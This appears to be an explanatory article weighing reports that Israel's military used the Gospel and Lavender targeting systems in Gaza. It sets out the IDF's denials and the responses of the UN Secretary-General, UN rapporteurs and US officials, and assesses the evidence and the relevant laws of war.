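# Official international reactions to reported Israeli AI targeting in Gaza

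## What was reported about Israeli AI targeting, and what does Israel say?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two computer systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets in the Gaza Strip during the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures, to a human analyst. Lavender handles information about people. Intelligence officers told journalists that it marks individuals as suspected militants, while the IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In both accounts, people still decide whether to attack, so these are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

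The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. By the IDF's count, Israel hit 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, or roughly 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the eleven-day war of May 2021. Intelligence officers said that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks, and journalists wanted to know why that had not happened again.

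### The reports of 2023 and 2024

On 30 November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian online magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel, an AI system, processed more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could and recommended bombing sites in real time, including the homes of suspected junior militants. One former officer said a person would check each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Five sources said each target file for a private home listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. One of them said a general order called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to attack any target whose file listed five or fewer likely civilian deaths. The British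 newspaper The Guardian published its own report in December.

Some of this was already on the record. On 2 November 2023, the IDF Spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told an Israeli newspaper that an AI-based targeting unit had generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war. He said the army had at times produced 50 in a year before that.

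+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), another joint investigation with Local Call, made Lavender public on 3 April 2024. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. Fortune (2024) noted the next day that +972 had also shared their accounts with The Guardian. Because the two outlets' stories rest on the same six people, neither confirms the other.

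### From surveillance data to a strike

The officers said Lavender analyses mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The military's data scientists feed it records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identifies traits those people share and searches for them in everyone else. +972 did not obtain the list of traits, but it took examples from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, described a similar machine. The examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

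Somebody then has to choose the rating above which a person counts as a target, and that threshold changed. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence staff. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and that this made the program more likely to flag civilians who communicated in similar ways.

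According to the sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people from Lavender's output and found it 90% accurate in identifying ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence behind each name. For junior suspects, officers only had to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent "20 seconds for each target" on this and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not catch what he described as the most common error, when a Hamas member had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

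Other software linked each marked person to a family home. One such program, Where's Daddy?, alerted a targeting officer when the person went inside, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. The sources said the army struck people at home largely because they were easier to find there. In several cases, nobody checked again before the bomb fell, and the target had already left or had never been there.

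One source said officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians alongside each junior operative in the first weeks of the war; another put the limit at 15. B. recalled that the limit dropped to five after a week and later rose again. On several occasions, the army approved more than 100 civilian deaths when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save expensive munitions, and such a bomb usually brought down the whole house.

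### How much weight the figures bear

The best-known number, up to 37,000 people marked, comes from four of the six officers. B. said this was a peak and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. The 20-second figure is one man's estimate of his own routine. The limits of 15 and 20 come from two people who disagree.

The officers also differ on how long this lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the sources said approval to adopt Lavender's list wholesale came about two weeks into the war, and A. said the high limits on civilian deaths stayed in place for most of the time he served. +972 does not reconcile these statements, so the period in which officers bombed straight from the list could have been quite short.

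The New York Times gave some support to the reported limits on civilian deaths. On 26 December 2024, it reported an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The IDF (2025) replied a month later that claims about the war's first weeks contained inaccuracies or lacked context.

People often combine the 37,000 and 90% figures. If the accuracy found in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, or about 3,700. This figure is an illustration of scale. Even if the check was sound, a sample of, say, 400 names would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800. The changing threshold matters more, because a list drawn up at a lower rating would probably contain a larger share of mistakes than the one the staff had sampled.

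The 3,700 figure is also not a count of people killed. Some people on the list never came home while the software was tracking them. Others lived in high-rise buildings, where the army did not want to use a costly precision bomb on a junior man. The figure also excludes everyone who died beside a target, whether or not Lavender had marked the target correctly. The true number of deaths from wrong identification could be higher or lower.

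### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, places three duties on an attacker that bear on these reports.

- **Distinction**: attack only military targets, meaning fighters and objects of military use, and never civilians as such.
- **Proportionality**: even when the target is lawful, do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.
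- **Precautions**: take feasible steps to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing that spare civilians.

A mistaken strike does not by itself break these rules. Legality depends on what the attacker knew, and could reasonably have found out, before firing. The 20-second check matters in this dispute because officers who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and who had time to look further, would struggle to argue that they had done what was feasible.

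A standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths raises a proportionality problem, because killing a foot soldier brings far less military gain than killing a brigade commander. The sources said nobody weighed civilian deaths against military gain case by case. For comparison, +972 cited Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said the allowance there for a low-level commander was typically zero.

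### Israel's answer

The IDF published the full reply that it had sent to The Guardian in April 2024. Its main points were these:

- The IDF "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or that tries to predict whether a person is one.
- The "system" in question is "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".
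- Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own rules.
- Commanders assess military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, never by category.
- Most munitions used are precision-guided, and unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries.

It also rejected "outright" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target and that this policy had not changed during the war. That does not settle whether the practice changed. The officers said that before October 2023 the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. In a Guardian report archived by the AI Incident Database, sources said that a legal adviser used to sign off on each person.

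The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The IDF says the Gospel suggests that an analyst "focus his or her research on certain physical objects" with a likely link to an armed group. The analyst then checks the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and a different person, an operational commander, decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, Lavender organises existing intelligence on suspected operatives, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that either tool selects targets autonomously or that the military uses them unlawfully. This account of the Gospel as a source of research leads is much more modest than the IDF Spokesperson's in November 2023, which advertised a tool for producing targets "at a fast pace".

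Both sides agree that the IDF used the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, that the tools sift more intelligence than analysts could handle unaided, and that a person approves each target. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The six officers partly echoed the IDF's complaint that Hamas places fighters and military assets among civilians.

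+972 and the IDF disagree about whether Lavender rates people at all. In April 2024 the IDF denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. This may have been an earlier tool, since +972 dates Lavender to the later war, but the IDF's denial was not limited to Lavender. "Col. Yoav" also stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which is the IDF's position too.

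The IDF and the officers also disagree about how closely anyone checked the results and about fixed limits on civilian deaths. On both points, they disagree partly because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in a few chaotic weeks. Both accounts can be true, because an army can require independent review even if nobody in the targeting room has time for it. Target files and review logs from October 2023 could settle the matter, but the IDF has included none in its replies.

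### The film *NAZA*

The argument intensified again in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the +972 investigations, which premiered at the Venice film festival on 10 September. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) describe three years of night-time interviews on Tel Aviv rooftops with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer says that in hundreds of cases he knew in real time that a family was at home and then approved the strike.

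The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was "a premeditated, calculated, and intentional act". Their conclusion goes well beyond the 2024 report, whose sources spoke mainly of haste and lenient rules, though some also spoke of revenge. Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the testimonies in +972, Local Call and The Guardian, so the film's 24 sources may include some of the six officers from the 2024 report, and the two numbers can't simply be added together.

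The IDF responded on 11 September that it "categorically rejects these allegations". It said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served in the IDF, and that only humans select and approve strikes. Less than two weeks later, a military official told the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first and had no access to the others. The military's statements about the interviewees seem inconsistent, unless the official was relying on what they say in the film.

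The IDF followed with a detailed rebuttal on 1 October, and Ben Kimon (2026) listed its seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" and that Lavender is a database that assists analysts. It said binding directives have never automatically approved a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as the 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander that a person in the film cites. It also said that it never approved a strike in which it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number", and that it assesses the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

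The denial about AI depends on the word "independently". The officers who spoke in 2024 said the human role had become a formality, not that software acted with no human present, so saying that people make the decisions does not answer their charge. The denial about numbers is firmer but also incomplete. In 2024 a source told +972 that the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023, and the IDF did not say whether 300 is "close to" 500.

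The IDF had a fair complaint about the film's method. According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the filmmakers did not put their allegations to the military before release and refused to give it a copy, so the military relied on the account of a representative who attended a public screening and on other public material. It also objected that the film cites no directives or records and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. Outsiders cannot check the claims without such details. This objection applies less to the 2024 investigation, which named commanders, dates and neighbourhoods and quoted residents who had survived the strikes.

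The soldiers in the film hid their identities because they feared Israel would retaliate. In a statement on 11 September, the IDF said that military orders oblige any soldier who witnesses a violation of the law to report it, and that "this also applies to individuals who were interviewed for the film". On that view, a soldier who saw a violation and told only the filmmakers would have broken orders, which gave the soldiers some reason to stay anonymous. The Guardian put the film online for free on 7 December 2026, and i24NEWS reported that the IDF again disputed its allegations.

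## What did the UN Secretary-General and UN human rights experts say?

UN reactions to the Lavender report began within a day. Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, had commented on social media by 4 April 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres raised AI targeting with reporters in New York on 5 April, and on 15 April five other special rapporteurs issued a joint statement about it. Later UN documents repeated the claims, mostly citing the same journalism or the joint statement.

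### Guterres on 5 April 2024

In *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, held to mark six months since the Hamas attack, Guterres spoke mostly about aid, hostages and a ceasefire, and devoted four sentences to AI. He said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that Israel's bombing campaign used AI "as a tool in the identification of targets", especially in crowded residential areas, resulting in many civilian casualties. He said that "no part of life and death decisions" affecting whole families should be "delegated to the cold calculation of algorithms". He added that he had warned "for many years" about turning AI into a weapon and reducing the role of human agency. He said AI should benefit the world, not help in "waging war on an industrial level, blurring accountability".

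In the first of those sentences, Guterres attributed both the use of AI and the resulting casualties to "reports". The second is a very broad principle. Taken literally, "no part" would rule out software that only suggests a building to an analyst, because the suggestion contributes to the decision. He may only have meant that a machine should not make the final choice, but the IDF and the officers who spoke to +972 agree that a person made it. None of the three journalists who questioned him asked which he meant. They asked about an investigation into the killing of aid workers, a border crossing and a Security Council resolution.

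Guterres did not name Lavender, the Gospel or +972 Magazine. He announced no inquiry into either system and no finding that the use of either had broken the law. In the same remarks, he called for "independent investigations" into the deaths of humanitarian workers, after seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen were killed earlier that week. He said 196 humanitarian workers had died in the war, "we want to know why each one of them was killed", and any investigation would need Israel's cooperation. He also blamed the Israeli military's "strategy and procedures" for letting such mistakes multiply. That phrase could cover how the army picks targets, but he did not make that connection.

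The IDF rejected +972's claims the same day. According to The Times of Israel's *UN chief ‘deeply troubled’ by reports Israel using AI*, it again denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it did not strike when the expected collateral damage was excessive. This only partly addresses Guterres's remarks, because he spoke of identifying targets, which can be buildings as well as people.

### Ben Saul on disproportionate attacks

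Saul made a narrower, legal point about the officers' claim that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. If that was true, he wrote, many Israeli strikes "would constitute the war crimes of launching disproportionate attacks" (Dawn, *Israel could be committing war crimes of ‘disproportionate attacks’ with AI system*, 2024).

His argument would be the same if analysts had found every target by hand, because the possible crime lies in the number of civilians the army was willing to kill. But his social media post left out a step. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, an attacker commits this crime by launching a strike knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive to the military advantage. A ceiling of 20 does not show that officers expected 20 deaths in any particular strike, so a prosecutor would have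 to show what they expected each time. The target files would be the obvious place to look for that evidence.

### The experts' statement of 15 April 2024

The five signatories were Balakrishnan Rajagopal (special rapporteur on adequate housing), Francesca Albanese (the occupied Palestinian territory), Reem Alsalem (violence against women and girls), Michael Fakhri (food) and Paula Gaviria Betancur (internally displaced people). The UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs, but the UN explained beneath the statement that they are unpaid, are not UN staff and serve "in their individual capacity". The statement therefore does not commit the UN or its member states. None of the five has a mandate for weapons or technology, and they wrote mainly about destroyed homes.

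They attached conditions to some of their claims and none to others.

| Subject | What the experts said | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? | "If proven true", their use alongside weaker human checks helps explain the scale of death and destruction | Yes |
| Night strikes on family homes with unguided bombs | They were "especially concerned" about the "alleged use of AI" | Yes |
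| Target selection in the first six weeks | AI systems "seem to have been largely relied upon" | Partly |
| High-rise "power targets" | Israel "apparently" bombed some buildings simply to shock the population | Partly |
| Destruction of homes and infrastructure | It is a crime against humanity, "a domicide", and involves war crimes and acts of genocide | No |
| Israel's aims | There is "little doubt" that they go far beyond defeating Hamas | No |
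| Responsibility | Israel and the countries that supported the war bear legal and moral responsibility | No |

None of the experts' unconditional claims depends on AI. They based their case about housing on the extent of the damage, saying that 60 to 70% of Gaza's homes had been destroyed or partly damaged. That case would be no weaker if Lavender turned out to be the simple database that the IDF describes. For the "acts of genocide", they relied on *Anatomy of a Genocide*, a report that Albanese (2024), one of the signatories, had just submitted to the Human Rights Council.

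The statement's opening line combines the two kinds of claim. The experts deplored the "purported" use of AI and related orders "leading to an unprecedented toll", treating the use of AI as unconfirmed but stating its effect as fact. In the headline of UN News' *Gaza*, the experts condemned the "AI role in destruction by Israeli military" without that qualification, although the article itself called the use of AI "alleged".

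"Domicide" is not a crime under existing law. In *Domicide*, Rajagopal (2026) used the word for the widespread or systematic destruction of homes and the civilian infrastructure that people need to survive, and proposed that states make it a separate international crime. When he and his colleagues called the destruction "a crime against humanity, a domicide" in 2024, only the first term was an established legal category.

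Rajagopal lists existing war crimes that could still cover the destruction of homes, including attacks on civilian objects and extensive destruction that military necessity does not justify. He also points to the crimes against humanity of forcible transfer, persecution and other inhumane acts. Prosecutors would have to prove the elements of one of these crimes. The huge scale of the destruction would be evidence, but for most of the charges they would also need to show why the army hit the buildings and what its commanders knew.

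### Testing the figure of 15,000 deaths

The experts linked AI to the death toll, saying that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", occurred in the first six weeks after 7 October, when the army seemed to rely largely on AI to select targets.

The word "civilian" is wrong here, because the experts in effect counted everyone killed as a civilian. Further down, they gave the total toll as "over 33,000 people killed", and 15,000 is 45% of that, so "almost half" is a share of all deaths. The total came from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, whose figures did not separate civilians from combatants, as The Times of Israel noted at the time.

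The size of the experts' error depends on which estimate of dead fighters one accepts. Israel said in early April 2024 that it had killed more than 13,000 gunmen in Gaza. If that is accurate, about 20,000 of the 33,000 dead were civilians, and the same proportion would mean about 9,000 civilians among the 15,000 killed in the first six weeks. Rajagopal cites Israeli military intelligence data, reported by +972, indicating that at least 83% of those killed up to May 2025 were civilians. That proportion would give about 12,500 for the first six weeks. Both results are rough, since fighters probably made up a different share of the dead under bombing than in later ground combat. But if the civilian share stayed fairly constant, the first six weeks would still account for about 45% of civilian deaths, so the experts may have been wrong about the count but roughly right about the proportion.

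The experts were also right that the deaths were concentrated in the first six weeks. Those weeks made up about 22% of the time between the Hamas attack and the statement. Roughly 2,500 people died per week in that period, around three times the later rate of about 850 per week.

Rapid, AI-assisted target production is one possible reason, but several other things happened in the same six weeks. By Rajagopal's figures, the Israeli air force had dropped some 6,000 bombs by 12 October, more than a week before Lavender's list was approved, according to +972's sources. The ground invasion began on 27 October. Officers described the use of unguided bombs and high limits on civilian deaths in these same weeks. The UN human rights office examined six attacks on places such as residential buildings, refugee camps and a market between 9 October and 2 December, all with suspected heavy bombs, some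 of up to 2,000 pounds. Global Issues' *Laws of war likely 'consistently violated' in Israeli strikes on Gaza* (2024) reports 218 confirmed deaths from the six attacks.

These causes cannot be separated by dates alone. To say how many deaths AI caused, an investigator would need to know, for each strike, whether software had proposed the target, what checks followed, and whether the army would have hit the same place anyway. Even then, it might be impossible to attribute some deaths to a single cause. If Lavender wrongly marked a man and an officer then accepted 15 civilian deaths to kill him, both the software and the limit on civilian deaths contributed to those deaths.

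### What later UN documents added

The UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024) has a paragraph on AI. The General Assembly created this committee in 1968. Its members are the governments of Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, and its mandate covers only Israel's conduct.

The committee wrote that "credible media reports" showed the army lowering its criteria for targets while accepting more civilian deaths per fighter. It added that soldiers were "reportedly authorizing strikes in a matter of seconds". It then concluded, without hedging, that the approach "systematically disregards" Israel's duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Its evidence on AI was seven press articles and the experts' statement of April 2024. Three of the articles came from +972, and a fourth was The Guardian's report on the same six officers who had described Lavender to +972.

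The committee was even blunter in the press release that the UN (2024) published on 14 November, which treated Israel's "use of AI-assisted targeting, with minimal human oversight" as an established fact. The evidence in the committee's report does not justify dropping the word "reportedly".

Israel did not respond to the committee's requests for cooperation and has never let it into the occupied territories. The committee therefore had no Israeli files or witnesses on targeting. But the IDF had publicly denied the account in April and June 2024, months before the committee's report, and the report's paragraph on AI does not mention these denials.

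Rajagopal returned to the subject in his February 2026 report, which covers Gaza, Myanmar, Sudan and Ukraine. He repeated the main claims about all three systems with the word "reportedly", citing +972 and the statement he had signed in 2024. He wrote of "over 37,000 potential targets", whereas the officers had described a peak of up to 37,000 marked people. In discussing the law, he says the "reported use" of the systems raises "serious concerns" about distinction, proportionality and precaution, but his list of the conduct covered by the report includes reliance on AI to target homes "in a manner that is disproportionate and indiscriminate", without the word "reportedly".

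He also cited newer reports that Unit 8200 stored millions of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service for use in targeting, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in September 2025. These reports concern the surveillance data behind targeting and don't establish how Lavender worked or how carefully officers checked its output.

Rajagopal also asked more of governments than Guterres did, calling on all states to "cease and prohibit relying on artificial intelligence for targeting during combat operations". This would ban the Gospel even if it does only what the IDF says it does. He had asked in February 2025 to visit Israel and the occupied territory, but Israel did not answer.

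The repetition across these three UN documents adds very little evidence. The five experts reacted to the press reports, the Special Committee cited the press and the experts, and Rajagopal cited +972 and the experts. On how the army used Lavender, all three rely largely on the same few anonymous officers from +972's original article. Those officers may well be telling the truth, but the UN documents don't independently corroborate their accounts.

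Albanese (2025) took a different approach in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, a report on which companies supply and profit from Israel's occupation and the war. She counts technology firms among the sectors involved. She drew on more than 200 submissions, built a database of about 1,000 corporate entities, and put her allegations to more than 45 of those she named, of which 18 replied. This method can help show who sold what to whom, but it is less suited to establishing how officers used the names a system displayed. She gave companies the right of reply, but the army holds the disputed facts about targeting.

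The gravest UN findings on Gaza do not depend on the AI claims. The Commission of Inquiry, a panel of independent investigators set up by the Human Rights Council, concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. According to *Israel targeted Gaza children resulting in genocide, UN inquiry says* (Le Poidevin, 2026), the Commission reported in June 2026 that Israeli authorities and forces had deliberately targeted Palestinian children, who made up around 30% of those killed. These findings concern intent, whereas the officers' account of Lavender mostly describes haste and tolerance of error, which would more naturally support a charge of recklessness or of failing to take precautions.

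The UN human rights office, whose staff are UN employees, published its own report in 2026 on the period up to May 2025. A Justice Info article, *UN demands Israel prevent 'genocide' in Gaza*, summarises the report's findings that many killings "appear unlawful" and that Israel repeatedly attacked civilians and protected buildings. The article does not mention AI. Volker Türk, who heads the office, called on Israel to ensure that its military "does not engage in acts of genocide", which is more cautious than the commission's finding that genocide had already taken place. Israel has repeatedly denied committing genocide, but that denial does not address how its targeting software worked.

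### Who speaks for the UN?

These people and bodies have different standing, though news reports often attribute all of their statements to "the UN". Guterres and Türk are UN officials. The rapporteurs speak for themselves, the Special Committee consists of three governments, and the Commission of Inquiry reports independently. None of them is a court or can compel Israel to hand over targeting records.

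The difference caused a public dispute in August 2026. Shapiro (2026), in *Special rapporteurs ‘completely out of control’ regarding Israel*, reported that Guterres had used those words about several rapporteurs, while denying that the UN as an institution was biased against Israel. His spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, then said Guterres had meant the process of their work and not its content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN clarifies Guterres’ ‘out of control’ remarks on Special Rapporteurs*. Given that clarification, the remark is weak evidence about whether the April 2024 statement was accurate, but it does show that the Secretary-General was far from treating the rapporteurs' words as his own.

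Within two weeks of the premiere of the film *NAZA*, UN human rights office spokesperson Thameen Al-Kheetan condemned hate speech and incitement to violence against its directors, as Haberler's *BM Sözcüsü Al-Kheetan, NAZA yönetmenlerine yönelik nefret söylemini kınadı* (2026) reported on 22 September. He asked the Israeli authorities to protect them and called for an independent investigation into the threats, not into the soldiers' claims about how Israel chose its targets.

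## How did the United States and other governments respond?

The White House first responded within a day of +972's report on Lavender. Its national security spokesperson, John Kirby, told CNN on Thursday 4 April 2024 that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified its content, according to Al Arabiya's *US looking into report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. The IDF denied the report the same day, and Dawn quoted it calling information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

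A reporter also asked Kirby about Lavender at that afternoon's press briefing. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024), the reporter asked whether the White House knew of an AI program with "only 20 seconds of human supervision", and whether it believed that AI "can be used in this way". Kirby said "I'm not aware of it" and promised to get back to the reporter. The CNN interview probably came later, because in it he discussed a report that Israel's security cabinet had approved opening the Erez crossing into Gaza, while at the briefing he was still waiting for Israel to announce its next steps.

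The same reporter raised the subject again in a White House press call on 5 April, asking whether the United States would seek an investigation into the IDF's use of AI. Kirby said, "We're still looking at that," and went on to talk about hostage negotiations. None of the other 13 reporters who asked questions during the 40-minute call mentioned AI.

The White House does not appear to have said publicly whether it finished looking into the report or what it found. Kirby never described a formal inquiry, and "looking into" the report could have meant only that staff were reading it and asking Israeli officials about it. His remarks are weak evidence that Washington took the allegations seriously and do not show whether the allegations were true.

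The reporter's second question on 4 April was what the US government thought of such a short check. Kirby could have answered without verifying anything by speaking conditionally, as the UN rapporteur Ben Saul did at about the same time. The US government also had a policy to draw on, since the State Department had hosted a two-day meeting on responsible military AI only two weeks earlier. Kirby may have been unprepared on the first day, but he had no answer on the second day either.

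### The week of the World Central Kitchen strike

Both briefings were mostly about the Israeli strike that had killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, one of them a dual US citizen, earlier that week. Kirby said the strike prompted President Joe Biden's call to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu on 4 April. In the roughly 30-minute call, Biden said US policy on Gaza would depend on what Israel did next to protect civilians and aid workers. The administration wanted Israel to open more crossings, let in more trucks, reduce the violence against civilians and share information with aid organisations in real time. It also wanted a ceasefire and a hostage deal.

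Kirby did not ask Israel to change how it used software to find targets. He came closest on 5 April, when he said the United States would look at Israel's "strike procedures" to make sure it was doing everything it could to prevent another mistake like the strike on the charity's convoy. A reporter on the call said that, by the IDF's account, officers had misidentified the charity's three vehicles and believed a Hamas gunman was in the convoy. The officers who spoke to +972 described misidentification on a much larger scale, but the administration gave only a holding answer to that. It had some reason to treat the two differently, because Israel had admitted the strike and disciplined officers within days, while the Lavender report was two days old and relied on anonymous sources, and Israel denied it.

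The United States left even the investigation of the aid convoy strike to Israel, and Kirby said it had no plans to conduct its own. He called Israel's inquiry "independent" because the agency behind it did not report directly to the IDF chain of command. He also ruled out placing Americans in Israeli control rooms, saying of Israel, "They're a sovereign country." When a reporter asked about American-made weapons, he said the Pentagon could not confirm which weapons Israel had used in a given strike. If so, US officials would have had even more trouble establishing how long an analyst had spent checking a name before a strike.

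US intelligence agencies may have known more than the spokespeople said. At a Pentagon briefing in early May, a reporter said Kirby had spoken that day about the US continuing to help Israel target Hamas leaders, including Yahya Sinwar. Pentagon press secretary Pat Ryder declined to give details.

### Pressure over bombs

By then, Ryder said, the administration had paused one shipment of 1,800 bombs of 2,000 pounds and 1,700 bombs of 500 pounds, mainly because of the damage the heavier bombs could do in a crowded city such as Rafah, in southern Gaza. He had no figure for civilians killed by US-supplied weapons. When a reporter asked whether the Pentagon was interested in finding out, he talked about aid deliveries and Israel's defence instead.

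The pause could have limited some of the harm that the Lavender officers described. With fewer heavy bombs, Israel might have killed fewer people when it struck someone listed by mistake, however that person came to be listed. But Ryder justified the pause by citing Israel's operation in Rafah and did not link it to AI.

In February 2024 Biden issued a memorandum requiring countries that receive US military aid to give assurances about how they use it. That spring the State and Defense Departments accepted Israel's assurances as reliable despite circumstances "that raise serious concerns", according to *President Biden Issues Memorandum Requiring Assurances from Recipients of US Military Aid*. The memorandum covered arms and services that the United States had transferred. The Gospel and Lavender are Israeli military systems, so they would matter under it mainly if Israel dropped US-made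 bombs on targets that they had helped to find. Accepting Israel's assurances therefore did not mean that the departments had found its targeting software lawful.

On 19 September 2024, Democratic senators Welch and Durbin asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for information about AI in armed conflict (*Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*, 2024). They wrote that AI was entering "weapons and targeting systems, as exemplified by the current Israel-Hamas war", and cited an article in +972. They did not name Lavender or the Gospel, or accuse Israel of breaking the law. They were writing as individual legislators, so the letter does not represent US government policy.

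Most usefully, the senators asked how much of any apparent increase in risk to civilians when an army uses a new AI tool is due to the nature of the technology, how much to its reliability, and how much to a lack of clear policies. In the officers' account of Lavender, the reported 10% error rate is a matter of reliability. Letting officers adopt the list without reading the intelligence behind each name was a policy decision, as was the number of civilian deaths the army would accept. A more accurate program would have reduced the error rate without changing either policy. The senators asked for a reply by 21 October and suggested that the State Department could cover other countries' digital tools in its annual human rights reports.

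### The US-led declaration on military AI

Welch and Durbin also pointed out that Israel had not endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with international law, including IHL, and that they will use it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and no inspectors or court enforce it.

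The declaration contains ten measures, and 54 states had endorsed it by the March 2024 meeting, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), so the senators' figure of 45 was probably out of date. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States agreed to chair three working groups on putting the measures into practice.

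The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI* (Vergun, 2024) states this explicitly and describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or generating recommendations. The Gospel would count as AI under this definition even if it does only what the IDF says, because it recommends physical objects for an analyst to research. Lavender is harder to classify, because a program that rates people from 1 to 100 would clearly count, but a database that only cross-references records might not. The Lieber Institute's commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, notes that endorsing states accept "a range of interpretations" of "AI", which leaves each government some room to decide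 which of its tools are covered.

In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel wrote that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration, so it probably did so after the senators' letter. It also noted that it had voted for the December 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI that prompted the submission. In the submission, which does not mention Gaza, the Gospel or Lavender, Israel argued that AI could help armies follow IHL and that such technologies "should not be negatively stigmatized".

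Israel then listed principles and practical measures that it considered basic and widely shared. It said that states should carry out legal reviews of military AI, personnel should use it with "appropriate care", and senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications". A 20-second check that a suspect is male would be hard to describe as appropriate care when the result may be a bomb on a family home. The IDF would presumably reply that its directives require much more, and the declaration gives other endorsing states no way to find out who is right. Israel also appears to have endorsed the declaration about a year or more after the weeks the officers described, so the endorsement is evidence of its stated policy, not of what happened in October 2023.

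At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the countries present agreed to a newer declaration on governing the technology in war, but the United States and China did not. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee reported for Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A country's decision to sign or not does not amount to a position on Israel's conduct in Gaza.

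### *NAZA* and the International Criminal Court

In September 2026, five days after the film *NAZA* premiered, Hamas made a more direct demand, calling on the International Criminal Court (ICC), UN bodies and human rights organisations to "document the testimonies" in the film and use them in investigations, as Bihler (2026) reported in *Hamas seizes on Israeli film ‘NAZA,’ urges ICC to use testimony*. Hamas is a party to the war, and it presented the film as support for its claim that Israel committed genocide, which Israel rejects. The appeal relied on what the film's 24 Israeli interviewees had said, so it does not corroborate them, but Hamas's use of the soldiers' accounts does not make them less credible.

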